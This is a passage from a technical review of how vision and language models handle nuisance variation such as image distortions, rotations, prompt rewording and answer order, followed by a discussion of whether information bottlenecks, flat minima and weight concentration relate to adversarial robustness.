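| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched: strips and colours displaced | 69.8% | 96.8% |
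| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures drawn on top | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines: picture redrawn as bent lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic: picture rebuilt from other small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers: patches of other images pasted on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, completing 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes, and they earned bonuses for good performance. For each distortion, Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model. The two were about equal on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard.

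Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not just distortions they have already seen. A few years earlier, people had done far better than the best models on distorted images. The result seriously challenges the view that web-scale training helped only by exposing models to more distortions. The large differences between models with the same pretraining data also suggest that exposure isn't the whole explanation, although part of that spread may come from the different distortion intensities.

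However, a model can outperform people without being invariant. The vision transformer in the table went from 99.8% on clean images to 24.6% with stickers. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because stickers can hide the object completely. But further training recovered 43 points, so the images still contained a good deal of information that the original model had not used. The recovered accuracy may slightly overstate how much, since the retrained model could have learned cues that people wouldn't use.

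The comparison with people also favours the models somewhat. It uses the best of 58 models separately for each distortion, so it doesn't show that any single model matched people on all six, and it uses the best of only 19 people, who had limited time. Li and colleagues think the models probably also used background pixels, which would help when stickers cover the object. If so, some of the apparent robustness comes from a shortcut that could fail on objects in unusual settings.

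The models' errors support this caution. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, κ, which is 1 if two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If they actually do so on 80%, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Between people and the newer models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models, so accuracy had improved but the models' mistakes had not become more like people's.

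The LAION-C results are evidence that the best web-trained models can cope with some new distortions, but not that their representations are invariant to nuisances in general.

### Rotations and multimodal models

Large vision-language models are still sensitive to simple input changes. *RemoteShield* (2026) summarises studies in which image corruptions substantially affected the models' answers, with effects that varied by task and model family.

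In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the share of truly rotated pairs that each of three models recognised. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since been superseded.

| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |
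| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 73.2% | 5.7% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 55.1% | 13.5% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 78.6% | 31.6% |

The models rarely mistook different photographs or sketches for rotated copies, so most of their errors on these images were failures to recognise true copies. Qiu and colleagues conclude that apparent invariance on photographs depends on recognising familiar objects rather than comparing shapes. The drop from photographs to sketches fits this conclusion, but GPT-5.2's results on letters do not, because it recognised fewer rotated pairs of printed English letters than of characters from mostly unfamiliar scripts. The photographs and sketches were turned by multiples of 90°, while the characters were turned by 10° to 90°, so the rows for images and characters are not directly comparable.

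The models did better when asked whether the two images showed the same object, so some of the wrong answers may come from how they interpret or reason about the question rather than from a change in how they represent the object. But Qiu and colleagues also measured the representations directly in four image encoders, the parts of such models that process images. The representations of an image and its rotated copy were very similar up to about 30° and generally less similar at larger angles, so none of the encoders was strictly invariant to rotation.

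*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that rotating a picture also made Google's Gemma-3 give inconsistent open-ended descriptions of it, and that further training on rotated pictures corrected the failures. As with sketches, the improvement came from adding the missing variation to the training data.

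## How language models respond to changes of wording and format

A multiple-choice question can vary in ways that don't change the right answer. The options can appear on separate lines or run together in a sentence, and their order can change. The question can be reworded, contain a typing error, or appear next to an irrelevant sentence. A language model that ignored these nuisances would always give the same answer.

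### What counts as a nuisance in text

Nuisance variation is harder to identify in text than in photographs because people choose their words to show what they want, so the wording can carry information about the right answer.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to imagine a creature on an alien planet and counted how many of ten biological features, such as legs or eyes, differed from those typical of Earth animals. One rewording of the prompt replaced "creature" with "organism" and made other small changes. Every model's average score rose, and the mean across models went from 4.1 to 6.5 out of 10. Plants and microbes are organisms but are not usually called creatures, so a careful human writer might also respond differently to the new wording. In open-ended tasks like this, the best answer can depend on the wording, so a change of wording is not always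 nuisance variation.

It is easier to tell which variations are nuisances when a question has one right answer, but some cases are still unclear. The position of an option in a multiple-choice question is a nuisance only if examiners place the correct answers at random. Most numbers in a school arithmetic problem are needed for the solution, so there is some basis for a model trained on such problems to use an irrelevant number.

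Researchers can also mistake a change of meaning for a change of wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that an early version of their benchmark included a reworded instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. A model that understood both versions would therefore have looked unstable.

### Early findings

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the separators, capitalization and spacing in prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that such choices moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the work that followed. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased prompts on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38%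 with the worst.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, the added clause was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. All these results come from models that are now several generations old.

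### How scoring can exaggerate sensitivity

Some of the early variation came from how researchers scored the answers. In a common method, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and treats the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared probability scoring with asking another AI model whether a written answer matched the correct one. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the AI judge. The AI judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30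 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were stable with either that program or the AI judge.

However, a model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The models got only 73% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. The share ranged from 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. The models always produced their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

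Average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Correctness can therefore be almost independent of the template even when changing the template changes which questions a model gets right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise found that models often get one phrasing of a question right and another wrong.

Probability scoring also depends on how the benchmark words its answers. Suppose the correct option is "automobile", with a log-probability of −6, and a wrong option is "bicycle", with −4. The model loses the mark, even if it would have given "car" a log-probability of −3. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a method called ParaEval, which scores each option by its most probable paraphrase:

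score of option i = max over wordings j of log P(aᵢⱼ | question).

The method tries up to six wordings of every option, including the wrong ones.

To measure the distortion, Janeiro and colleagues trained English models on 120 billion tokens of text and Spanish models on a translation of the same text. At 1 billion weights, the English model scored 71.6% on easy science questions under probability scoring, and the Spanish model scored 66.3%. When the models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. ParaEval reduced such gaps to less than one point on every benchmark and for every model size they trained, up to 8 billion weights.

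They also replaced only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in the smallest model and 14 points in the larger ones. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 5 to 8 points.) Part of this rise is automatic, because the correct option is scored on the best of several wordings and each wrong option on only one. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points, partly for the same reason.

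Janeiro and colleagues report similar changes in open models with 70 billion and 120 billion weights, so the artefact persists at larger sizes. ParaEval tests whether a model has learned an answer in some form. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording, and Janeiro and colleagues note that averaging over wordings would measure robustness better.

### Which changes do the most harm

Models are still sensitive when they have to state an answer themselves. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied four kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

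- word-level changes, such as typing errors, extra spaces and missing common words
- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
- added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases with new vocabulary or sentence structure.

An AI judge checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the changes most likely to affect meaning. The question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

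| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

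All the models except GPT-5 handled paraphrases well. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this result may overstate their robustness, because an AI model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. Padding hardly affected the commercial models but greatly lowered the scores of some open ones. The models had to reply with an answer letter, so some of that drop may come from wrongly formatted replies rather than wrong choices. The padding is a milder test than the clauses in *GSM-Symbolic*, since a persona doesn't look like part of the problem.

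Two changes together can lower accuracy far more than either change alone. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in correctness into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to wording. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then

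total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second term, which reflects wording, made up about half the total for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Wording can account for a large share of the variance even when it affects few questions. If a model always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and answers the other five correctly in half of their versions, wording accounts for 51% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the second term also includes any random variation between runs.

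Rewording a prompt can improve a model's results as well as worsen them. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) includes a study that sorted rewordings by the type of linguistic change and tested five models on 120 tasks, with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. Reworded instructions improved results by an average of 6.4% in title generation, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.0% in text completion. Because the study aimed to find better prompts, these gains are evidence that models are sensitive to wording but don't show how much an ordinary rewording would change the results.

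### The order of answers

Moving the correct answer from A to C changes both its position and its letter, and Janeiro and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer certain letters. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% if every correct answer is at A and 80% if none is. If the correct answers are spread equally across four positions, it scores 85%, and that score alone does not show that the model favors A.

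AI judges, models that grade the work of other models, tend to prefer whichever candidate they see first. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues that covered 12 judges and more than 100,000 evaluations. The preference was stronger in some judges than in others, and it mattered most when the two candidates were close in quality.

### Rewording the instructions of AI judges

An AI judge can remove scoring artefacts only if its judgements are stable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models grading tasks from 12 datasets, wording each task five ways. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

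When the models repeated a task with identical wording and almost no random sampling, agreement between runs (κ) was 0.89. Agreement across different wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's results table, although the text gives 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models were more consistent when judging whether evidence supported an answer (0.69) than when rating open-ended replies from 1 to 10 (0.28).

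The result is less alarming than it looks, partly because Fleiss' κ counts ratings of 7 and 8 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 10, which exaggerates instability on long scales. Also, with a moderate amount of random sampling, agreement between repeated runs of the same wording was only 0.39, so in ordinary use random variation may cause as much disagreement as rewording does.

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate the effect of rewording from a judge's inconsistency on identical prompts. They gave 25 judges from six providers 880 items, each in two wordings, and repeated every request. They measured the effect of rewording as a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across wordings. For example, if a judge gives the same verdict on 96% of repeats and 90% of reworded requests, rewording lowers agreement by 6 percentage points.

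Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks in the benchmark. On two of them, the reduction exceeded the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues set for practical importance. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was in rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It was still the largest after they merged the ratings into two categories, so the length of the scale doesn't fully explain it.

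### Studies that found little change

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. When they reworded 262 of these questions, the share of answers from four recent models that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

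However, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval ran from −5.6 to +3.8 points for Kimi K3 and from −22 to +10 points for Jev 1.13, a model that outputs structured decisions instead of text. The study therefore gives no evidence of a shift but does not rule out a moderate one.

In *KairosAgent*, Feng, Shan and colleagues (2026) rephrased part of the standing instructions for a forecasting model with 4 billion weights. Its accuracy changed by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three subject areas. These changes are small, but they come from only one rewording, tested on one specialised model.

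These results are compatible with the large effects in other studies. Both measure the average effect of one careful paraphrase, whereas the largest figures compare the best and worst of many formats. If 12 wordings shifted accuracy at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best and worst would typically differ by about 3.3 points. The type of change also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points under the worst paraphrase but 6.49 under the worst word-level change. Many of the early figures also came from weaker models and from scoring methods that penalise answers in an unexpected form.

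### Scale and reasoning

Larger models are less sensitive to some changes. Across Romanou and colleagues' four kinds of change, Llama 3.1 lost an average of 11.5 points with 8 billion weights and 5.7 with 70 billion. Most of the improvement was on padding and added material. The loss from word-level changes fell only from 9.4 to 7.1 points, and GPT-5 lost 9.3. Larger models don't always do better even on padding, where Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as much as Qwen3 4B.

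In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models that score the success of recorded attempts at a task. Within each model family, rewording the task description tended to switch the verdict between failure and success more often in the larger models.

The newest models with published results on rewording include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were both given Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's alien-creature test. Across six wordings, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. The average for each reworded prompt came from only ten responses, but chance would typically move GPT-6 Astra's by only about 0.3 points. These models clearly respond to wording, but the results are weaker evidence that they fail to ignore nuisance variation, because some of the rewordings may have changed what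 the prompt asked for.

Reasoning before answering has helped only a little in tests so far. When Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typing errors, missing common words or extra spaces, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses might be smaller at a higher setting. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to rewording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen3 model less robust. Another possible remedy is to train on several formats of each question, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does.

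### Hidden states across paraphrases

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers where inside the model a change of wording has its effect. To find out, they have to check whether the answer depends on the differences in activations that the change causes.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested how wording affects models' agreement with 239 statements about public policy. They rewrote the statements without changing the policy, for example by using the passive voice or moving the emphasis ("What the organizers should be able to request is…"). Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with each version on a scale of 1 to 7.

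In Gemma-3 4B, these rewrites typically shifted the rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points. By comparison, ratings of different policies typically differed by 2.10 to 2.31 points, and repeated answers to the same prompt differed by at most 0.42. The 12B version was somewhat steadier, with shifts of 0.53 to 0.92 points. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because a change of emphasis can hint at a different claim.

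The larger models also switched less often between agreeing and disagreeing. But Huang and colleagues counted a switch only when the model had a clear leaning on both versions, and Gemma-3 12B had a clear leaning in only just over half of cases. Part of its apparent stability could therefore come from more neutral or uncertain answers.

To trace the effect, Huang and colleagues ran each model on a rewritten statement but replaced the activations at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from the original statement. They measured how much this reduced the distance between the distributions of ratings for the two statements. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, would count as restoring 75% of the original behaviour. Replacing the output of middle-to-late layers restored the most.

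The experiment gives causal evidence that wording changes the activations in ways that affect the answer. Only the results for earlier layers are informative, because the model computes its rating entirely from the last layer's activations, which guarantees the result there. Huang and colleagues replaced activations only at the last position, because rewriting a statement changes its number of tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show where in the statement the difference arises, or how similar the representations of two paraphrases are before the model combines the information in each into an answer.

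## Whether compressed networks are more robust

Researchers have tested the theory directly by varying how compressed a network is and measuring its robustness. They have studied restricted activations, flat minima, and networks with fewer or less precise weights. Restricting activations has the best record of improving robustness, though mostly against corrupted images rather than deliberate attacks.

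### Training with a bottleneck

The information bottleneck objective contains I(z;x), which is too hard to compute for a large network. In 2017 Alexander Alemi and colleagues proposed the variational information bottleneck, which penalises an upper bound instead. The network maps each input x to a bell-shaped distribution p(z|x), draws a random z from it, and predicts the label with a classifier q(y|z). Training minimises the average of

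−log q(y|z) + β · log [p(z|x) / q(z)],

where q(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution that is the same for every input. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The average of the logarithm in the second term is I(z;x) plus the KL divergence between the true overall distribution of z and q(z). That divergence is never negative, so a low penalty guarantees a low I(z;x).

This penalty also charges for information about the label, which the network needs. The conditional entropy bottleneck avoids this by giving each class its own reference distribution q(z|y):

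−log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · log [p(z|x) / q(z|y)].

The logarithm's average is now an upper bound on I(z;x|y), which equals I(z;x) − I(z;y). This quantity limits nuisance information in the theory of minimal representations, so the objective follows that theory about as closely as a practical training method can. Lowering ρ strengthens the bottleneck by raising the penalty's weight, from 0.007 at ρ = 5 to 1 at ρ = 0.

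Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used a simple version. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation f(x) in the last hidden layer and learned a centre μ_y for each class. The average penalty is ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖². A photograph of a mug whose activations are 3 units from the mug centre has an average penalty of 4.5 nats, so training pulls the activations for mug photographs together until the noise hides most of the differences between them. They removed the noise for testing.

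On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck networks had between 93.9% and 95.1% accuracy on ordinary images, about the same as a network without a bottleneck. Under an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change to the image, their accuracy stayed above 80%, compared with 66% for the network without a bottleneck and 45.7% for a well-known adversarially trained network. Many of the bottleneck networks also beat the adversarially trained one under the type of attack used in its training, and networks with stronger bottlenecks were generally more robust. These bottleneck networks had no batch normalisation, and those that did rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

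Corrupted images gave a similar trend. Strengthening the bottleneck from ρ = 5 to ρ = 0 lowered the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10 from 61.2 to 52.0. (The paper also says that networks with ρ below 1 failed to train on this dataset, which is hard to square with this result.)

Fischer and Alemi then trained 86 networks on ImageNet, using versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The bottleneck raised ordinary accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. It also lowered error on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. For one ResNet-152, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 0.09% to 17.09%.

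### Why an attack can fail on a fragile network

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss and can stall where it vanishes, which may have inflated Haldar and colleagues' results. For example, changing a photograph in some direction might leave the score for "mug" at 5 until the change reaches 0.02, where the score drops to −5. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.031 could cause this drop. But the score is constant around the original photograph, so the gradient there is zero and the attack never moves. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

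Random starting points can expose the problem. If the score drops at 0.02 in both directions, a random start between −0.031 and 0.031 has a 36% chance of landing where the network errs, and with ten starts there is a 99% chance that at least one does. Real images have thousands of dimensions, so a random start is much less likely to land on an error, but it may still land where the gradient is informative.

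Korshunova and Stutz looked for such signs in bottleneck networks. On handwritten digits, networks with the variational bottleneck had accuracy above 10% against a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to half its full range. Changes that large can turn every image the same plain grey, on which no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the attack had failed to find changes that would have worked. With a smaller limit of 0.2 of the range and a 40-step attack, adding random restarts reduced accuracy to zero.

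On CIFAR-10, even some networks without a bottleneck beat the published score of an adversarially trained network under a standard 20-step attack. All the networks without a bottleneck scored zero against a stronger collection of attacks. Scores for networks with the conditional bottleneck varied greatly with the random seed, and the best was 15.8%. The loss of that best network was nearly flat around a test image, which explains why weaker attacks failed. Korshunova and Stutz considered the evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks give any adversarial robustness.

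They also built a problem with two inputs to test whether the variational bottleneck finds a minimal representation. The sign of the first input, which ranges from −10 to 10, always gives the label. The sign of the second, which ranges from −1 to 1, agrees with the label 90% of the time but adds no information once the first is known. A minimal representation would keep only one bit, the sign of the first input. The trained network relied on both inputs, so shifting the second by 1 caused errors. A penalty on information therefore doesn't guarantee a minimal representation, even in a simple case.

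Gradient obfuscation can't explain the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, because those images are fixed and not found using gradients. These gains probably hold up, although part of them may reflect the networks' higher ordinary accuracy, and Fischer and Alemi did not separate the two. The 17.09% figure is less reliable, since Korshunova and Stutz did not retest the ImageNet networks and attacks of that kind had overestimated robustness on CIFAR-10. So the gains that hold up best are average-case gains, as one would expect from a theory based on mutual information.

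### Flat minima and distribution shift

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used a measure of sharpness that avoids Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection. They allowed each weight to change by up to a fraction r of its own size and recorded the largest rise in the training loss:

max over |δᵢ| ≤ r|wᵢ| of L(w + δ) − L(w).

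In the main comparison r was 0.002, so a weight of 0.5 could move by 0.001.

They applied the measure to 72 versions of CLIP, the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings. They report rank correlations between sharpness and test error, so a negative value means that sharper networks made fewer errors. For example, a correlation of −0.5 would mean that the sharper network made fewer errors in 75% of pairs. (One summary sentence in the paper has "generalization" in place of "error", which reverses the meaning.)

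Sharpness did not predict which copies were most accurate on ImageNet. Under distribution shift (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches), flatter copies consistently tended to do worse. The learning rate is a likely reason, and flatness itself may have done no harm. Copies fine-tuned at higher rates tended to be flatter, but they also moved further from CLIP's original features, which came from much more varied data.

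Andriushchenko and colleagues took 50 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on sentences where shortcuts such as relying on shared words give the wrong answer. The copies differed only in their random seeds, so the learning rate cannot explain the results. On one group of these sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04. D'Amour and colleagues' results raised the possibility that some property other than test accuracy could identify the robust copies, but this measure of sharpness could not.

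Flatter networks did have lower test error in one narrower setting, among small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation. Across different kinds of augmentation, the correlation was either 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers corrected for the scale of the networks' scores. The relationship was even less clear on corrupted images.

A later paper, *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024), measured the sharpness of each layer in nine fine-tuned copies of CLIP. Averaging the weights of a fine-tuned copy with those of the original often gives a network that is more accurate under shift than either, but sometimes the average is no better than the original. In the copies for which averaging failed on ImageNet-A, the shifted data used in the study, at least one layer had almost zero sharpness. Setting a random half of that layer's weights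 to zero before averaging prevented this failure in two of those copies.

Here too, flatness accompanied worse performance under shift. But the evidence is thin, because the detailed results cover at most four copies, and a layer with almost zero sharpness also appeared in successful averages at peak accuracy. Abdollahpoorrostam measured sharpness on the shifted images, whereas the theory concerns the training loss. A layer can also be flat because the rest of the network makes little use of it.

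### Flat regions around adversarial examples

Sharpness can also be measured at a single image, including one that an attacker has altered. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, used a formula that involves only the last layer:

sharpness = ‖W‖² · ‖z‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

W is the last layer's weights, z is the representation it receives, and pⱼ is the probability given to class j. The final sum depends on how confident the classifier is, but not on whether it is right. If "mug" and "bowl" each have a probability of 50%, the sum is 0.5. If one has 99%, the sum is about 0.02, whichever one it is. For a photograph of a mug, 99% for "mug" gives a loss of 0.01 and 99% for "bowl" gives a loss of 4.6, so the same flatness can occur with a very low or a very high loss.

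Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness during ten-step attacks on four kinds of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, it rose for about three steps, as the image approached and crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. They named this flat region, where the network is confidently wrong, the "uncanny valley". In adversarially trained classifiers, the valley was further away and took a stronger attack to reach. Attacks on three language models, including Llama 2, rarely reached a truly flat region, perhaps because text changes in discrete steps and the attacks were weaker.

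A follow-up, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), varied flatness directly by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. If the layer has no offsets, this leaves every prediction the same, but larger factors make the cross-entropy loss flatter, as Chen and colleagues had warned. With large factors, the rise in loss under a very weak attack shrank almost to zero. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed nearly constant along the attack's path and then rose abruptly.

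The experiment confirms that small changes to an image raise the loss less when the loss is flatter near that image. It also shows that, even then, such changes can still change the label the network predicts.

Walter and colleagues also used sharpness to bound how much an input change can raise the loss at a minimum. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the bound. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples average to zero, but individual gradients need not be zero. The bound leaves out the individual example's gradient, which dominates when the input change is small.

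Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, whereas the bound allows only 0.000011.

The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo took the last hidden layer's activations for 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets and shifted them by 0.1% of their length in the worst direction. In every case the loss rose by more than the sharpness term allowed, and the omitted term was typically about 11 times larger than that term. A corrected bound,

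rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²,

held in all the tests. Here d is the change in the activations, g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. To turn this into a guarantee about input images, one must also know how strongly the earlier layers amplify a change.

### Reconciling these results with the sensitivity bounds

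Ma and Ying's inequality doesn't have this error, because it limits the input gradient itself. But it applies to squared-error loss at or very near the training examples, whereas the CLIP tests involve cross-entropy and images unlike the ones used for fine-tuning. It also gives only an upper limit, so a sharp network can still be insensitive to input changes. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* proves that flat minima tolerate some distribution shifts, but the proof covers only shifts that correspond to small changes in the weights, and nothing suggests that replacing photographs with sketches is such a shift.

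Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that adversarially trained networks were more robust when their loss on attacked images was flat with respect to the weights. They did not expect flatness of the ordinary loss to be linked to robustness in the same way. In their example of the rescaling problem, doubling one network's weights lowered its largest curvature from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness.

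The information in the weights depends on more than flatness, because the KL divergence that defines it also grows with the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior P. For a fine-tuned network, a natural choice for P is a distribution centred on the pretrained weights.

Suppose this cloud has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a particular weight. In a flat solution, the weight tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, but fine-tuning has moved it by 0.3. In a sharper solution, it tolerates a standard deviation of only 0.01 but has moved by only 0.05. The weight holds about 4.8 nats in the flat solution and 1.9 nats in the sharp one. The flatter copies of CLIP had moved further from the original features, so they may have held more information in this sense. If so, their poor results under shift would be consistent with the theory, but nobody has measured the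 information in those copies.

### Networks that depend on a few neurons or directions

Besides pruning single weights, engineers can compress a network by deleting whole neurons or replacing a weight matrix with one that responds to fewer directions. Both methods work best when a few neurons or directions already account for most of the magnitude of a layer's weights. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this concentration makes a network easier to attack.

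A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, along different directions. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. Suppose this norm is 10 and there are 100 directions. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and those are equal, each is 5, so an attacker who aligns an input change with one of these four directions gets five times the effect as when all 100 are equal. Random changes don't get this increase, because they spread over all the directions.

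Barsbey and colleagues formalise this as an upper bound on the largest singular value:

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − ε) / (1 − s)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

Here h is the number of directions, k is the number of dominant ones, ε is the share of the singular values' total outside those k, and s measures how unequal the dominant singular values are. Multiplying such bounds across the layers, with a correction for how well the layers' strongest directions line up, gives an upper bound on how far an attack can move the representation.

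The bound is loose. In the example with four dominant directions, it gives 25, although the largest singular value cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 10. The bound is more useful for ranking networks. In small networks with two hidden layers, the resulting bound on the loss under attack correlated at 0.947 with the measured gap between loss under attack and ordinary loss.

The experiments test the mechanism more convincingly. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, using a penalty that concentrated its weights in fewer directions. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions and moved the representation further relative to its original size. This is good causal evidence because the researchers held the overall size of the weights (their Frobenius norm) fixed.

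The same pattern appeared in several convolutional networks, in vision transformers, and in a copy of CLIP fine-tuned with a penalty that favoured fewer active neurons. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the relative loss of robustness from concentration about the same. The weakness carried over to a new task when the researchers froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a new output layer for CIFAR-10. Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change makes the network misclassify many images. Increasing only the size of the weights made ordinary attacks easier but did not make networks more vulnerable to universal ones.

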